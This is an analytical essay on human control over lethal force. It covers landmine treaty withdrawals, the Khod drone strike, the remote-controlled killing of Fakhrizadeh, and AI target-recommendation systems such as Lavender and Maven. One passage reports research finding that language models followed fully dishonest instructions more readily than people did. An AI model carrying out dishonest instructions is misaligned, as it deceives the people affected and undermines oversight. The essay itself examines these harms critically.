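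The same explosive falls outside the definition if a soldier watches a path and fires it by hand when he sees an enemy. Australia's Act putting the treaty into national law (Federal Register of Legislation, 1998) excludes any "command-detonated munition" from the meaning of "mine". Soldiers can rig some munitions with either a tripwire or a hand-held trigger, and only the tripwire makes them illegal.

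The treaty also excludes mines designed for vehicles, even if they are built to explode when somebody tampers with them. Such a mine may kill a person trying to clear the road. Negotiators based the exclusion on what the designers meant to set off the mine, which is easier to check than who will eventually be near it.

A soldier who sets off a mine with a hand-held trigger may see that the person on the path is a farmer and let him pass. Someone who lays a mine that goes off when stepped on chooses where it goes but not who will step on it. It can explode with nobody watching, nobody can stop it once it is stepped on, and nobody may know who the victim is until then. Some modern mines destroy or disable themselves after a set time. This shortens the danger, but the mechanism can fail, and the mine can still kill a farmer who steps on it before the time is up.

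Burrough's principle would not by itself rule out every mine. A soldier who is present may shoot an enemy soldier without warning, so if an enemy soldier steps on a mine, the man who laid it has done indirectly only what he could have done directly. But he cannot know in advance who will step on it, and if a child does, he has done indirectly what no soldier could lawfully do in person. The treaty, like Iowa, deals with this by forbidding anyone to set the device at all.

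Mines and other explosive remnants of war killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the highest total since 2020. At least 84% were civilians. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) takes these figures from the campaigners' annual *Landmine Monitor*. The count includes casualties from shells and bombs that failed to go off when they should have, so it overstates the harm from mines alone.

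### Russia's neighbours leave the treaty

Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice on 27 June 2025 that they were leaving the Mine Ban Treaty. Finland followed on 10 July and Poland on 20 August (Human Rights Watch, *Landmines Action Needed to Reinforce Ban*, 2025). Each withdrawal took effect six months after notice, the last in February 2026, and 162 members remain. No humanitarian disarmament treaty had ever lost so many members (Abramson, *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, 2026).

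The governments blamed Russia's invasion of Ukraine. In the Polish Ministry of National Defence's *Statement by the Estonian, Latvian, Lithuanian, and Polish Ministers of Defence* (2025), the four ministers wrote that the threat to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had grown considerably and that their forces needed "flexibility and freedom of choice". A country at war cannot leave the treaty until the war is over, so a government that thinks it might need mines has to leave while still at peace. In *Legality and Reality* (2026), Delval and Rogers think that Ukraine's situation helps explain the timing of the withdrawals. Ukraine could not withdraw, so in July 2025 it announced it was suspending the treaty instead. The other members replied that the treaty does not allow this.

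Minefields slow attackers and push them towards ground that the defender's guns already cover. Delval and Rogers cite the fortifications that Russia built across southern Ukraine, whose dense minefields helped blunt the Ukrainian offensive of 2023. The Baltic states plan to lay anti-personnel mines only if fighting breaks out, though Estonia's defence minister said in March 2025 that his country had no plans to develop, stockpile or use them, according to Euronews (2025). Finland, Lithuania and Poland planned to start making them.

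Tollefsen and Evans (2025), two officials at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), dispute the military case for anti-personnel mines. In *Do anti-personnel mines still have military utility in modern warfare*, they argue that new technology has made the mines much less useful, while the harm to civilians remains severe. The ICRC also points out that Iraq laid nearly nine million mines before the 1991 Gulf War and that its opponents got through them in hours. Human Rights Watch's *Five European States Withdraw from Mine Ban Treaty* (2025) says the withdrawals put civilians at risk unnecessarily. A total of 101 Nobel laureates put their names to an appeal to the treaty's president.

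Neither example settles the argument. Iraq's opponents completely controlled the air and had bombed its army for weeks, while Ukraine could not do the same to Russia's army in 2023. But Russia's minefields also contained anti-vehicle mines, which the treaty has never banned, and Delval and Rogers say that their account of tactics covers landmines in general, so it is hard to tell how much the anti-personnel mines added.

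The most important choice here is between an unwatched mine and one that a soldier fires. A government that stayed in the treaty could still have used the second kind. It would have needed either people close enough to see the ground, who could die or run away, or cameras and a signal that the enemy could not jam. Armies value an unwatched mine because it stays in place and needs nobody's attention, which is also why it endangers civilians who wander into the minefield.

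The United States never joined the treaty, but under President Biden it restricted its use of anti-personnel mines. Abramson reports that the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, rescinded that policy in December 2025 and let commanders decide where and when to lay mines that are meant to stop working after a time.

### Who sees what in a drone strike

With an armed drone there is always somebody watching, and usually several people, none of whom need be in danger. The arrangement varies between countries and missions. In American strikes that support troops on the ground, these are the people most likely to be involved:

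| Person | What they normally see | What they can refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot | live video from the drone, maps and messages | to fire |
| Sensor operator, beside the pilot | the same video, from a camera that they point | to guide the missile |
| Analysts, often at another base | the same video, which they may be able to replay | nothing directly, though they can report doubts |
| Controller with the troops | sometimes the video, otherwise what the crew says by radio | to clear the attack |
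| Commander | sometimes the video, otherwise a description | to authorise the attack |
| Legal adviser, at a headquarters | a summary and sometimes the video | nothing directly, though they can advise that the attack is unlawful |

A guided missile normally needs both the pilot and the sensor operator, so they work under something close to a two-person rule. For a few seconds after the pilot fires, they may still be able to steer the missile away if, for example, a child runs into view. Few of the devices described so far let anyone change their mind after the triggering act, though Woodbridge's gallows at Wethersfield did.

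A drone crew's refusal has the same weakness as the missile officer's, since a commander may be able to send another aircraft. The analysts who describe the target cannot refuse to fire, but they may matter more. A lawyer who is told that the people in a truck are armed fighters preparing an attack will probably say, correctly, that soldiers may attack them. If the description is wrong, sound legal advice does not protect the people in the truck. In practice, the crew and the analysts share in the decision to kill whenever they choose how to describe the target to the commander.

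### Three vehicles near Khod

Before dawn on 21 February 2010, about a dozen American special forces soldiers and a larger number of Afghan troops were looking for insurgents around the village of Khod, in Uruzgan province, Afghanistan. An aircraft crew noticed vehicles a few miles away that seemed to be signalling to each other with their headlights. Intercepted radio messages suggested that a Taliban commander was gathering men for an attack.

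Two SUVs and a pickup truck were driving toward them. They carried around thirty Afghan civilians, including shopkeepers, students, and women with small children, who were travelling together because the road was dangerous.

A Predator drone followed the vehicles for more than three hours. Its crew was at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada, the analysts who studied its video were in Florida, and the army captain with the authority to order an attack was on the ground near Khod. The captain heard from the analysts only indirectly. They typed messages to the crew, the crew radioed the captain's controller, and the controller told the captain.

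The Los Angeles Times obtained a transcript of the crew's conversation and published much of it in 2011. Early on, the analysts reported at least one child. The crew in Nevada did not believe it, and one member complained that the analysts were quick to call out children but not rifles. The crew still passed on to the controller a count of 21 men of military age and two possible children. When the controller asked whether that meant teenagers or toddlers, the crew said they were about twelve years old, more like adolescents. The controller answered that a twelve- or thirteen-year-old with a weapon was just as dangerous. Within a short conversation, the two possible children had gone from being a reason for caution to being described as possible fighters, apparently without anybody getting a better look at them.

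Around sunrise the vehicles stopped and the passengers got out to pray. One of the crew took this as proof that they were the enemy force, because praying was "what they do". Later the vehicles turned away from Khod. The Americans took this for an attempt to outflank them, though it might also have suggested that the passengers had no interest in the soldiers.

The captain cleared the attack shortly before nine o'clock, when the vehicles were miles away and still not approaching. Two army helicopters fired the missiles while the drone's crew watched from Nevada. The helicopter crews stopped shooting when they saw women among the survivors, waving brightly coloured cloth. The drone's crew began to see children on their screen.

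Major General Timothy McHale investigated for the American command in Afghanistan and found that as many as 23 people had died and 12 had been wounded. A later American count was 15 or 16 dead, but village elders maintained that 23 had died, including boys aged three and four. McHale found that the captain had not understood who was in the vehicles, where they were going or what they were likely to do. He criticised the drone crew's "inaccurate and unprofessional" reporting, and found that they had ignored or played down signs that the convoy might not be hostile. He also blamed the command posts above the captain, whose staff had failed to analyse readily available information or get it to him. He criticised the delay in reporting that civilians had died.

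General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded the international force, disciplined six officers with letters of reprimand or admonition. He also apologised to President Hamid Karzai.

### How several observers became one

The watchers near Khod misjudged the convoy partly because they treated behaviour common to civilians and insurgents as evidence of insurgents. Both groups pray at dawn in Afghanistan, for example. If both are about equally likely to do something, seeing people do it should not change anyone's estimate of which group they belong to. The watchers also counted driving either towards the soldiers or away from them as evidence of an attack, so the convoy could hardly have done anything to clear itself.

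The number of independent observations also matters. Everyone in the chain depended on the same camera, and the crew could hear how certain the others sounded. Suppose the captain began with even odds that the vehicles were hostile, and one ambiguous movement on the video doubled those odds to 2 to 1, a probability of 67%. If the pilot, the sensor operator, an analyst and the controller all mentioned that movement, and the captain treated their comments as four independent reports, he would double the odds four times, to 16 to 1, and put the probability at 94%. These figures are invented, but anyone who hears the same observation from several people can make this mistake.

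The report of children was different, and especially valuable, because the analysts volunteered it against the general opinion. But they had no power to stop the attack, and the captain heard their report only after people who disagreed with it had reworded it.

The crew were afraid for the soldiers they had been sent to protect, so their reluctance to believe that children were present may not have been only indifference, though the transcript contains remarks that are hard to excuse. If a real attack had killed a dozen Americans while the crew argued about a blurred shape, another general would have questioned them about those deaths. This pressure pushes a crew towards reporting threats, even from seven thousand miles away.

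A drone pilot who doubted the attack could not have prevented it just by refusing to fire, because the missiles came from helicopters. Telling the controller that he was no longer sure would have been a far more effective way to refuse.

### A gun with nobody behind it

Mohsen Fakhrizadeh was a physicist whom Israel and Western governments regarded as the head of Iran's past nuclear weapons programme. On 27 November 2020 he was driving towards his country house east of Tehran, with his wife beside him, when a gun in a parked pickup truck fired at the car. When he got out, the gun fired again and killed him, but his wife was not hit.

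The first Iranian reports described a gun battle with several attackers. Within days, officials said that no attackers had been at the scene and that the gun had been operated remotely. Ronen Bergman and Farnaz Fassihi gave the fullest account in the New York Times in September 2021, drawing on American, Israeli and Iranian officials, many of them unnamed. They reported that the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, had carried out the killing. An operator more than a thousand miles away watched through cameras, confirmed that Fakhrizadeh was at the wheel and fired. Software adjusted the aim for signal delay and movement.

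A senior commander in Iran's Revolutionary Guards had described a larger role for the software, saying that the gun used artificial intelligence to pick out Fakhrizadeh's face and that this was why his wife survived. The two accounts may be partly compatible, because software might help to recognise a face and still leave a person to fire. No public evidence shows that the software also chose when to fire, which would have made the gun much closer to an autonomous weapon.

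Both sides had reasons to talk about advanced technology. Iranian security officials had failed to protect a man they knew was in danger, and losing him to a machine may have been less embarrassing than losing him to gunmen who got away. Israeli officials might have liked their enemies to fear such a weapon. The account with a human operator is more convincing because it comes from sources on several sides and explains what the software was for, but outsiders cannot check it.

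If it is right, other people had decided long before that Fakhrizadeh should die, much as a court has decided before a prisoner reaches the gallows, though no court had heard his case and he had no chance to answer. The operator had to confirm the target's identity, judge when to fire and avoid hitting Fakhrizadeh's wife. He could also have stopped firing after the first shots, when Fakhrizadeh got out of the car. Unlike the people watching the road near Khod, he did not have to work out from a blurred picture who was in the car.

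Distance probably affected the decision to order the killing more than the operator's decision to fire. Bergman and Fassihi report that the Mossad planned to kill Fakhrizadeh in Tehran in 2009 but called off the attempt at the last moment because it suspected an ambush. The risk to its own agents had protected him. With the gun, agents still had to bring the equipment into Iran and set it up, but none had to be there for the shooting. A government that no longer expects to lose its own people has one less reason to hold back, one that applied even if it had no sympathy for the target.

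The old rule about spring guns applies to a remote gun with little change. Outside an armed conflict, international human rights law allows a state to kill somebody deliberately only when that is strictly necessary to protect life. If an agent could not lawfully have shot Fakhrizadeh from the roadside, it was also unlawful to shoot him by remote control from another country. Defenders of the killing therefore have to argue that the roadside shot would have been lawful too, for instance as self-defence against a future nuclear weapon. Most international lawyers would want evidence of a much more immediate threat.

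### More time and more witnesses

A soldier at a checkpoint may have two seconds to decide whether an approaching driver is an attacker or just has bad brakes. If he waits and is wrong, he may die. The crew in Nevada had more than three hours and were in no physical danger, though the work may have affected them afterwards. They could ask questions, and people in another state could look at the same pictures. The equipment also kept a record, so McHale could establish who had said "children", who had said "adolescents" and when, in more detail than is usually possible after a firefight.

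These advantages ought to make a remote strike more careful than a shot fired in fear, but they did not do so near Khod or in Kabul on 29 August 2021. In Kabul, American drone crews followed a white Toyota for about eight hours because they believed its driver was preparing a bomb attack. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation. The missile killed him and nine members of his family, seven of them children. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the air force's inspector general, blamed confirmation bias and poor communication but found no violation of the law, and nobody was punished. In both cases the watchers spent much of their extra time collecting observations that fitted what they already believed.

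The crews in Kabul had stronger reasons to hurry than the captain at Khod. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber had killed about 170 Afghans and 13 American service members at the airport, and the Americans expected another attack. Said's recommendations included better checks for civilians before a strike and ways to counter confirmation bias. One way to counter it is to assign someone to argue that the target is innocent. This would help only if that person could see the video, speak directly to the commander and delay the attack until the commander had answered. An analyst in Florida could see the video but could do no more than type a message.

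Commanders are right to worry that any such delay could cost lives if the threat is real. But a long chain of people also makes it easy for nobody to feel that the decision is theirs. The analysts could say they had reported a child, and the crew could say they had passed the report on and had not fired. The captain could say he had acted on what he was told, and the helicopter crews could say he had cleared them to shoot. Most of these statements would be true. It would help if whoever authorises a strike had to state beforehand what evidence would change their mind, because then somebody could look for it.

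The captain near Khod faced a different choice from the soldier at the checkpoint. The vehicles were miles off and moving away, and he had a drone and two armed helicopters above them. He would have lost very little by waiting for them to turn back towards his men, even if every passenger had been a fighter.

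## When software picks the target, what does the person who approves it decide?

Near Khod, people spotted the convoy, described it and decided to attack it. In a target-recommendation system, software proposes people or places to attack, and a person decides whether to approve them. The officer who approves a strike may receive a name that nobody has considered, and may be the only person who asks whether it belongs on the target list.

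### Christo scores a seven

The usual sequence is data, score, threshold, list, approval and strike. Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, an interactive feature, follows an invented man called Christo through it. An army is watching a disused community centre and tracks every phone that enters. One phone sends a message that software translates as including the words "launching soon", and registration records link the phone to Christo. The army already uses software to score residents from 1 to 10 on how likely they are to belong to the enemy's forces, based on their calls, online contacts and camera sightings.

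Christo scores a seven, and the army classes everyone with seven or more as a fighter unless an operator rejects the rating. The analyst has three minutes to review the evidence because the case seems urgent. The analyst cannot read the dialect of the original messages, skips part of the file and confirms the rating. A commander quickly signs off and sends a drone to look.

Somebody set the threshold at seven. At eight, the software would not have classed Christo as a fighter. Somebody also decided that calls to enemy soldiers should raise a score, although soldiers' mothers and landlords call them too, and that an analyst should have a certain amount of time in an urgent case. These are lethal decisions about anyone who fits a description, and the people who make them can affect thousands of residents without seeing their names.

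### Twenty seconds

The best-known real system is Israel's Lavender. +972 Magazine's *Lavender* (2024) drew on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the Gaza war that followed Hamas's attack of 7 October 2023. They said the software rated almost every one of Gaza's 2.3 million residents from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. Its developers had given it data about known militants, and it searched the rest of the population for the same features. A book by the commander of an Israeli intelligence unit gives examples of features such a system could use, such as sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant or changing phones every few months, though people in a war zone often change phones anyway.

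The officers said that others had settled most of the important questions before a name reached them. Commanders had decided that every member of Hamas's military wing could be bombed at home, which they had previously allowed only for senior figures. According to a source who worked with the people who trained the software, they had included civil defence workers among the "Hamas operatives", which made it more likely to select civilians with similar patterns of calls. The army had also set in advance how many civilians an attack on a junior militant was allowed to kill. One officer said the limit was 15 and another said it was 20. Other software, including a program called "Where's Daddy?", sent an alert when a targeted man went home to his family.

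Officers could also change the rating at which a person became a target. On days when too few people scored high enough, they attacked people with lower ratings, and police officers and civil defence workers began to appear among the targets. At its longest, the list had about 37,000 names.

An officer called B. in the article said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, checking only that it was a man, for instance by listening to a voice. He said he had "zero added value as a human". At that speed, one officer could check all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or just over five working weeks. The check could catch a woman whom Lavender had marked by mistake, but not what B. called a common error, in which a militant had given his phone to his son, his brother or some other man.

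The officers said the army allowed such brief checks because intelligence staff had examined a random sample of several hundred names and found that 90% belonged to Hamas. If the sample contained 300 names, the true figure for that list was probably between 87% and 93%. The test was sensible, but its result applied only to the score threshold in use at the time. If 10,000 people score above that threshold, 90% of them militants, and officers then lower it to add another 10,000, only 60% of them militants, the list has 5,000 wrong names out of 20,000. The error rate is then 25%, but anyone who quotes the original test will still say 10%. The result also depended on who counted as a member of Hamas, which one source called "a vague boundary".

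The IDF, Israel's armed forces, denied most of this. It said it used no AI system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist", and that the supposed system was "simply a database" for comparing intelligence from different sources. It also said that its directives required analysts to examine each target independently, and that it assessed the expected harm to civilians for each strike.

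*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a paper from the British defence institute RUSI, points out that outsiders cannot fully check the claims without access to the army's systems. However, in a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University, an army commander who headed a data science centre had undermined the broadest part of the denial by describing a system that had learned from lists of known militants to find others like them. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," he said, adding that people made the final decisions.

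The lecture doesn't show how officers used Lavender later that year. The main evidence for that is the six officers' testimony, and the figure of 20 seconds seems to come from B. alone. The accounts also differ about how long the practice lasted. The article says that approval to adopt Lavender's lists wholesale came about two weeks into the war, while one officer said that the mass bombing of junior militants happened only in the first week or two. But the army's directives don't disprove the officers' testimony, because an officer can be ordered to examine every target independently and still not do it.

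Human Rights Watch (2024) examined four digital tools that Israel's army used in Gaza and concluded that they relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. The National's *Data-driven deaths* (2025) reported that target officers were apparently content with an 80% probability that a target was correct. If that estimate was accurate, one target in five would be wrong.

### Eighty wrong targets, all approved

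A simple example, with invented figures, shows how little a person's approval may guarantee. Software proposes 1,000 targets, of which 100, or 10%, are wrong. Reviewers catch one error in five. They reject 20 of the wrong targets and approve the other 80, so a person has approved every mistaken strike. The outcome depends heavily on the share of errors they catch:

| Errors that reviewers catch | Wrong targets approved | Wrong share of approved targets |
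|---|---|---|
| none | 100 of 1,000 | 10% |
| 20% | 80 of 980 | 8.2% |
| 50% | 50 of 950 | 5.3% |
| 80% | 20 of 920 | 2.2% |
| 95% | 5 of 905 | 0.6% |

The table assumes that reviewers never reject a correct target. A reviewer who rejected a random fifth of the names would also catch about one error in five. He would approve 800 targets, 80 of them wrong, so the error rate would still be 10%. To find out whether reviewers are exercising any judgement, an army would have to know how often they reject correct targets as well as how often they catch wrong ones.

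Reviewers will probably catch fewer errors when they have less time. Suppose an army considers 100 proposed targets, 10 of them wrong, and its reviewers have time to catch 80% of the errors, so they approve two wrong targets. The army then adopts software that is just as accurate as the old method but proposes 1,000 targets, 100 of them wrong. If the hurried reviewers catch only 20% of the errors, they approve 80 wrong targets, forty times as many as before, from ten times as many proposals.

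A reviewer may never notice that this is happening. If one proposal in ten is wrong, he can approve everything and be right nine times out of ten, and he may not hear about the errors. Better software could make him less alert. If one proposal in a hundred is wrong, he might check several dozen in a day without finding an error, and so stop expecting one.

### A dial from accuracy to profit

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer without checking it properly. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested for it among 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile, and could change their answers after receiving advice that supposedly came from a human analyst or an AI system. Those who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Automation bias appeared among people who knew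 a little and levelled off among those who knew most.

This pattern is a concern for armies because a short introduction to a targeting system might produce reviewers who trust it too much. The experiment does not prove this, because Horowitz and Kahn did not control how much each participant knew about AI, and those who knew more may have differed in other ways. The participants were also members of the public, and trained officers might behave differently.

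The people who set the threshold face a different temptation. Nils Köbis, Zoe Rahwan and colleagues studied something similar in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (*Nature*, 2025). Their participants reported the results of die rolls and earned more for higher numbers. About 95% were honest when they reported the results themselves. About 75% were honest when they gave a machine explicit rules for what to report, and about half were when they chose the data it would learn from. Between 12% and 16% were honest when they only set the machine a goal, on a scale from accuracy to profit.

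Participants who set a goal could get the machine to cheat without telling it to lie. Similarly, an officer can ask for more targets without saying that a policeman should die. B. recalled superiors shouting "Bring us more targets". Another officer told +972 Magazine that on a slow day he had added about 1,200 names to the tracking software on his own initiative. He said it had made sense at the time but in retrospect seemed like "a serious decision".

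The experiment suggests that an honest person can ask for a bad result more easily by setting a goal than by giving an order, though people may take far more care over a threshold than over a die roll.

Köbis and colleagues also had people write instructions in ordinary language for another person or a language model to follow. The language models were far more likely than people to carry out fully dishonest instructions. Simple safeguards reduced the difference but usually did not remove it. When an army replaces analysts with software, it may therefore lose people who would have objected before the list went for approval.

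### The school in Minab

The main American system is the Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir for the Pentagon. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes how it works. In 2024, US Central Command's version for the Middle East drew on 179 data sources. The software marks possible targets on live video with a yellow box. A user can select a target, compare the available weapons by distance, time and fuel, order the strike and watch the result, all on the same system. In exercises, about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of an American targeting team of more than 2,000 from the Iraq war.

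Maven helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, about ten times as many as had been possible before. That averages one target every 86 seconds, but it doesn't show how long a reviewer spent on each one, because many people were working at once and some of the targets may have been ready before the war. After a month the number had reached 13,000, according to O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*.

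One strike on the first day hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that a UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, 123 of them children. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

American records still listed the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Commercial satellite images from 2018 showed brightly painted walls and a football pitch, according to 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of American reporting on the Pentagon's investigation. American analysts noticed the changes in 2019, but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database.

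According to EconoTimes's summary of Bloomberg's reporting, sources said that Maven then recommended the site for attack, along with others, and that some Central Command staff trusted its recommendations too much. 凤凰网 reports that some had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information. Palantir said that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence. Some staff seem to have relied on the software for a check that the company did not consider its job. If reviewers skip a check because they wrongly believe the software does it, the errors that check would have caught get through.

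The retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. Bloomberg did not report that Maven had ordered the strike. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites sources who blamed people and outdated information. According to the article, reviewers who did not compare old and new satellite photographs would have had little reason to doubt that the site was military.

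This defence of the software makes the human approval look like a weaker safeguard. If the person who approved the strike saw only the outdated record, he could confirm that it described a military facility but could not tell that it was out of date. Specialists in preventing civilian harm might have looked further, but Bloomberg reported that they had not assessed the site and linked this partly to staff cuts.

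The Pentagon had still not published its findings by 26 November, according to O'Connor. Much of what is known about Maven's part therefore comes from unnamed officials, some of whom may prefer to blame the software and others to protect it. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reported that witnesses at a September hearing told Congress that human approval might not be enough to keep people in control of such decisions.

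Some software helps to find a person whom people have already decided to kill. In March, Israeli officials described a new classified AI platform that searched material from hacked street cameras, payment systems and other sources for clues to the movements of Iran's leaders, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). An officer who uses it to find a particular general may be wrong about where the general is, but he does not depend on the software to decide that the general should die, whereas B. depended on Lavender for that decision when an unknown man appeared on his screen.

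### Would people have done better?

People have also approved terrible targets without this kind of help. In 1988 the crew of the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. In May 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA had proposed the building because it believed it was a Yugoslav arms agency, and the databases that should have exposed the mistake did not show that the embassy had moved. An intelligence officer raised doubts with colleagues, but nobody stopped the attack. Minab looks very much like a repeat of Belgrade, with a wrong record and a warning that did not reach anyone who could act on it. Lawfare argues that the real problem is the Pentagon's flawed process for choosing targets, whether or not AI is part of it.

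Software might make some of these errors less common. Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told Congress that advanced AI can sift through large amounts of data faster than any analyst alone, and often more accurately. But in older Pentagon figures, reported by Air Force Times in March 2026, Maven correctly identified about 60% of objects, compared with 84% for human analysts. Maven's rate fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. Those figures were published in 2024, and Maven has improved a good deal since then, according to CSIS. Neither comparison shows how well a person and the software do together, and recognising a truck in a picture is a different task from judging whether to attack it.

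B. defended the software on different grounds. Everyone around him had lost someone on 7 October, and he trusted a statistical mechanism more than "a soldier who lost a friend two days ago". He was right that grief and anger can distort a soldier's judgement, and software isn't affected by either. But grieving and angry people had chosen Lavender's threshold and decided how many civilian deaths to allow, and several of the officers described an atmosphere of revenge. B. also said, "The machine did it coldly. And that made it easier." If he was right, the software removed some of the reluctance from individual decisions as well as some of the anger.

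Even if software makes each strike more accurate, it may lead to more mistaken strikes in total. Suppose that people working without it approve 100 targets, 15 of them wrong. With it they approve 980, of which 80 are wrong, as in the earlier example. Each strike is now a little over half as likely to be a mistake, but the army makes more than five times as many mistakes. A defender of the software can reply that the army also hits 815 more correct targets. The strength of this reply depends on whether those strikes helped win the war or end it sooner.

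They may not have done much in Iran. By July, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, had reportedly told the White House that the list of targets was mostly exhausted, but the war was still going on in late November. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". He also said military operators had very little time to review the intelligence behind each target, so mistakes were bound to happen.

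Armies could use the same technology to find reasons not to strike. Larry Lewis, who has advised the American government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features that would prevent such harm. A program might compare old and new satellite images of every proposed site and hold back any where a football pitch had appeared. This could have saved the children in Minab, if someone had the time to look at the images and the authority to remove the school from the list.

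### The last few hundred metres

Lavender and Maven propose targets for people to approve, but with many of Ukraine's drones, a person chooses the target and software finishes the attack. A pilot flies a small explosive drone towards a vehicle by watching live video, but jamming or hills often cut the signal in the last few hundred metres. With terminal guidance, the pilot marks the vehicle on the screen beforehand, and the software tracks its image and steers the drone into it, even after the signal has gone. Kateryna Bondar estimated in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025) that such technology raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to about 70–80%.

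The pilot has less control over the end of the attack than B. had, because without a signal he cannot stop the drone if a child walks up to the vehicle. But he has looked at that particular vehicle and chosen to attack it. B. could have stopped any strike by withholding his approval, yet by his own account he knew little more than that the target was male. The pilot may therefore have made much more of the decision to kill than B. did, even though the drone seems more worrying than Lavender if the only test is whether a machine completes the attack.

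Terminal guidance becomes close to an autonomous weapon if the software also searches for the target. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence said that Russia was using a drone, the V2U, that could find and select targets by itself. Ukrainian manufacturers were more cautious, at least in public. Air Force Times reported in March 2026 that one developer, Matviyuk, said automatic targeting picked up less than half of the targets because the rest were camouflaged. The Ukrainian companies it interviewed left the final strike to a person because they thought the risk of hitting the wrong thing was too high. This practical reason for keeping a person involved will weaken as the software improves.

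Some AI companies have tried to limit what armies may do with their software. Anthropic, whose language model Claude was used in Maven, refused in early 2026 to sign a Pentagon contract that allowed "any lawful use" and dropped the company's restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon then declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which required Pentagon contractors to remove Claude from their work for the department, and Anthropic went to court, according to CSIS. An argument for the Pentagon's position is that an elected government, not a supplier, should decide how a country fights within the law. Anthropic's position can be defended on the grounds that nobody should have to supply software for killing if they think it cannot do that safely. The advocacy group ARI, in its *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026), asked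 Congress to settle the matter by writing human control of lethal decisions into law. Anthropic's restriction on autonomous weapons would probably not have covered the strike on Minab. Claude helped to identify points of interest but did not directly create targets, The New York Times (2026) reported, and if Petraeus is right, a person approved the attack on the school.

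## What does meaningful human control require, and which designs meet it?

A law that required only a person's approval would not have prohibited the strikes that B. approved in Gaza, and probably not the strike on the school in Minab. Supporters of meaningful human control want a stricter law.

The group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in April 2013. British ministers had promised that the country's weapons would always be under human control, and the group asked what kind of control they meant. In a later paper, Roff and Moyes start from two claims they expect nearly everyone to accept: that a machine should not use force without any human control, and that a person who presses a fire button at a computer's prompt, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", does not really control anything.

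Acceptable control must therefore include some understanding of what the button does and whom it will kill. Roff and Moyes add that the technology must be predictable and reliable, the user must have accurate information about the weapon and its surroundings, there must be time to judge and intervene, and someone must be accountable for the result.

### Limits, knowledge and reasons

The ICRC concentrates on limiting the weapon and when people may use it. In May 2021 it called for bans on autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can adequately predict, and on those that target people. For other autonomous weapons, it proposed limits on the types of target, on how long and over how large an area they may operate, and on the situations in which armies may use them, such as only where there are no civilians. People would also have to supervise the weapons and be able to switch them off in time.

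The limits on time and area matter because whoever activates an autonomous weapon is judging in advance what it will find. Suppose a civilian lorry crosses each square kilometre of a district once every ten hours on average, and the weapon might mistake it for an army lorry. A weapon that searches one square kilometre for half an hour will meet a civilian lorry on about one mission in twenty. If it searches twenty square kilometres for five hours, it will meet an average of ten. The software is the same in both cases, but the commander can reasonably claim to have known what was there only on the short mission.

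ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) would let autonomous weapons attack only things that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. A bus that carried soldiers yesterday may be carrying schoolchildren by the time the weapon finds it, but a tank will still be a military object. The paper also proposes banning autonomous weapons triggered by the "presence, proximity or contact" of a person, the same words that define an anti-personnel mine. The ban would therefore treat a gun that shoots whoever walks in front of its sensor like a mine.

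In *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015), Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre put more weight on the user. They require operators to make informed, conscious decisions about using a weapon, and to know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to judge whether the attack is lawful. The weapon must also be designed and tested, and its operators trained, to ensure effective human control. Operators do not have to watch the weapon until it strikes. Horowitz and Scharre started from existing weapons, some of which, such as artillery shells, cannot be called back after firing.

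In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven ask how people can control a machine that acts without them. They adapt a theory of moral responsibility by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that people control what they do if the process behind it is their own and responds to reasons. The adapted version sets two conditions, tracking and tracing, for human control of a machine.

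A system meets the tracking condition if its behaviour responds to the relevant reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. One way to test this is to change a reason and see whether the behaviour changes. An army may want to attack enemy soldiers but not those who surrender. A weapon tracks that reason if it holds its fire when a soldier raises his hands, and fails to if it shoots him, however accurately. The condition is hard to meet because sensors are bad at recognising many of the relevant facts, such as whether a man lying beside a rifle is wounded or taking aim.

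Tracing requires that the outcome lead back to at least one designer or user who was in a position to understand what the system could do and to recognise that others could rightly hold them responsible for its effects. Having a person in the loop is not enough to meet these conditions, and a system might in principle meet both with nobody at the trigger.

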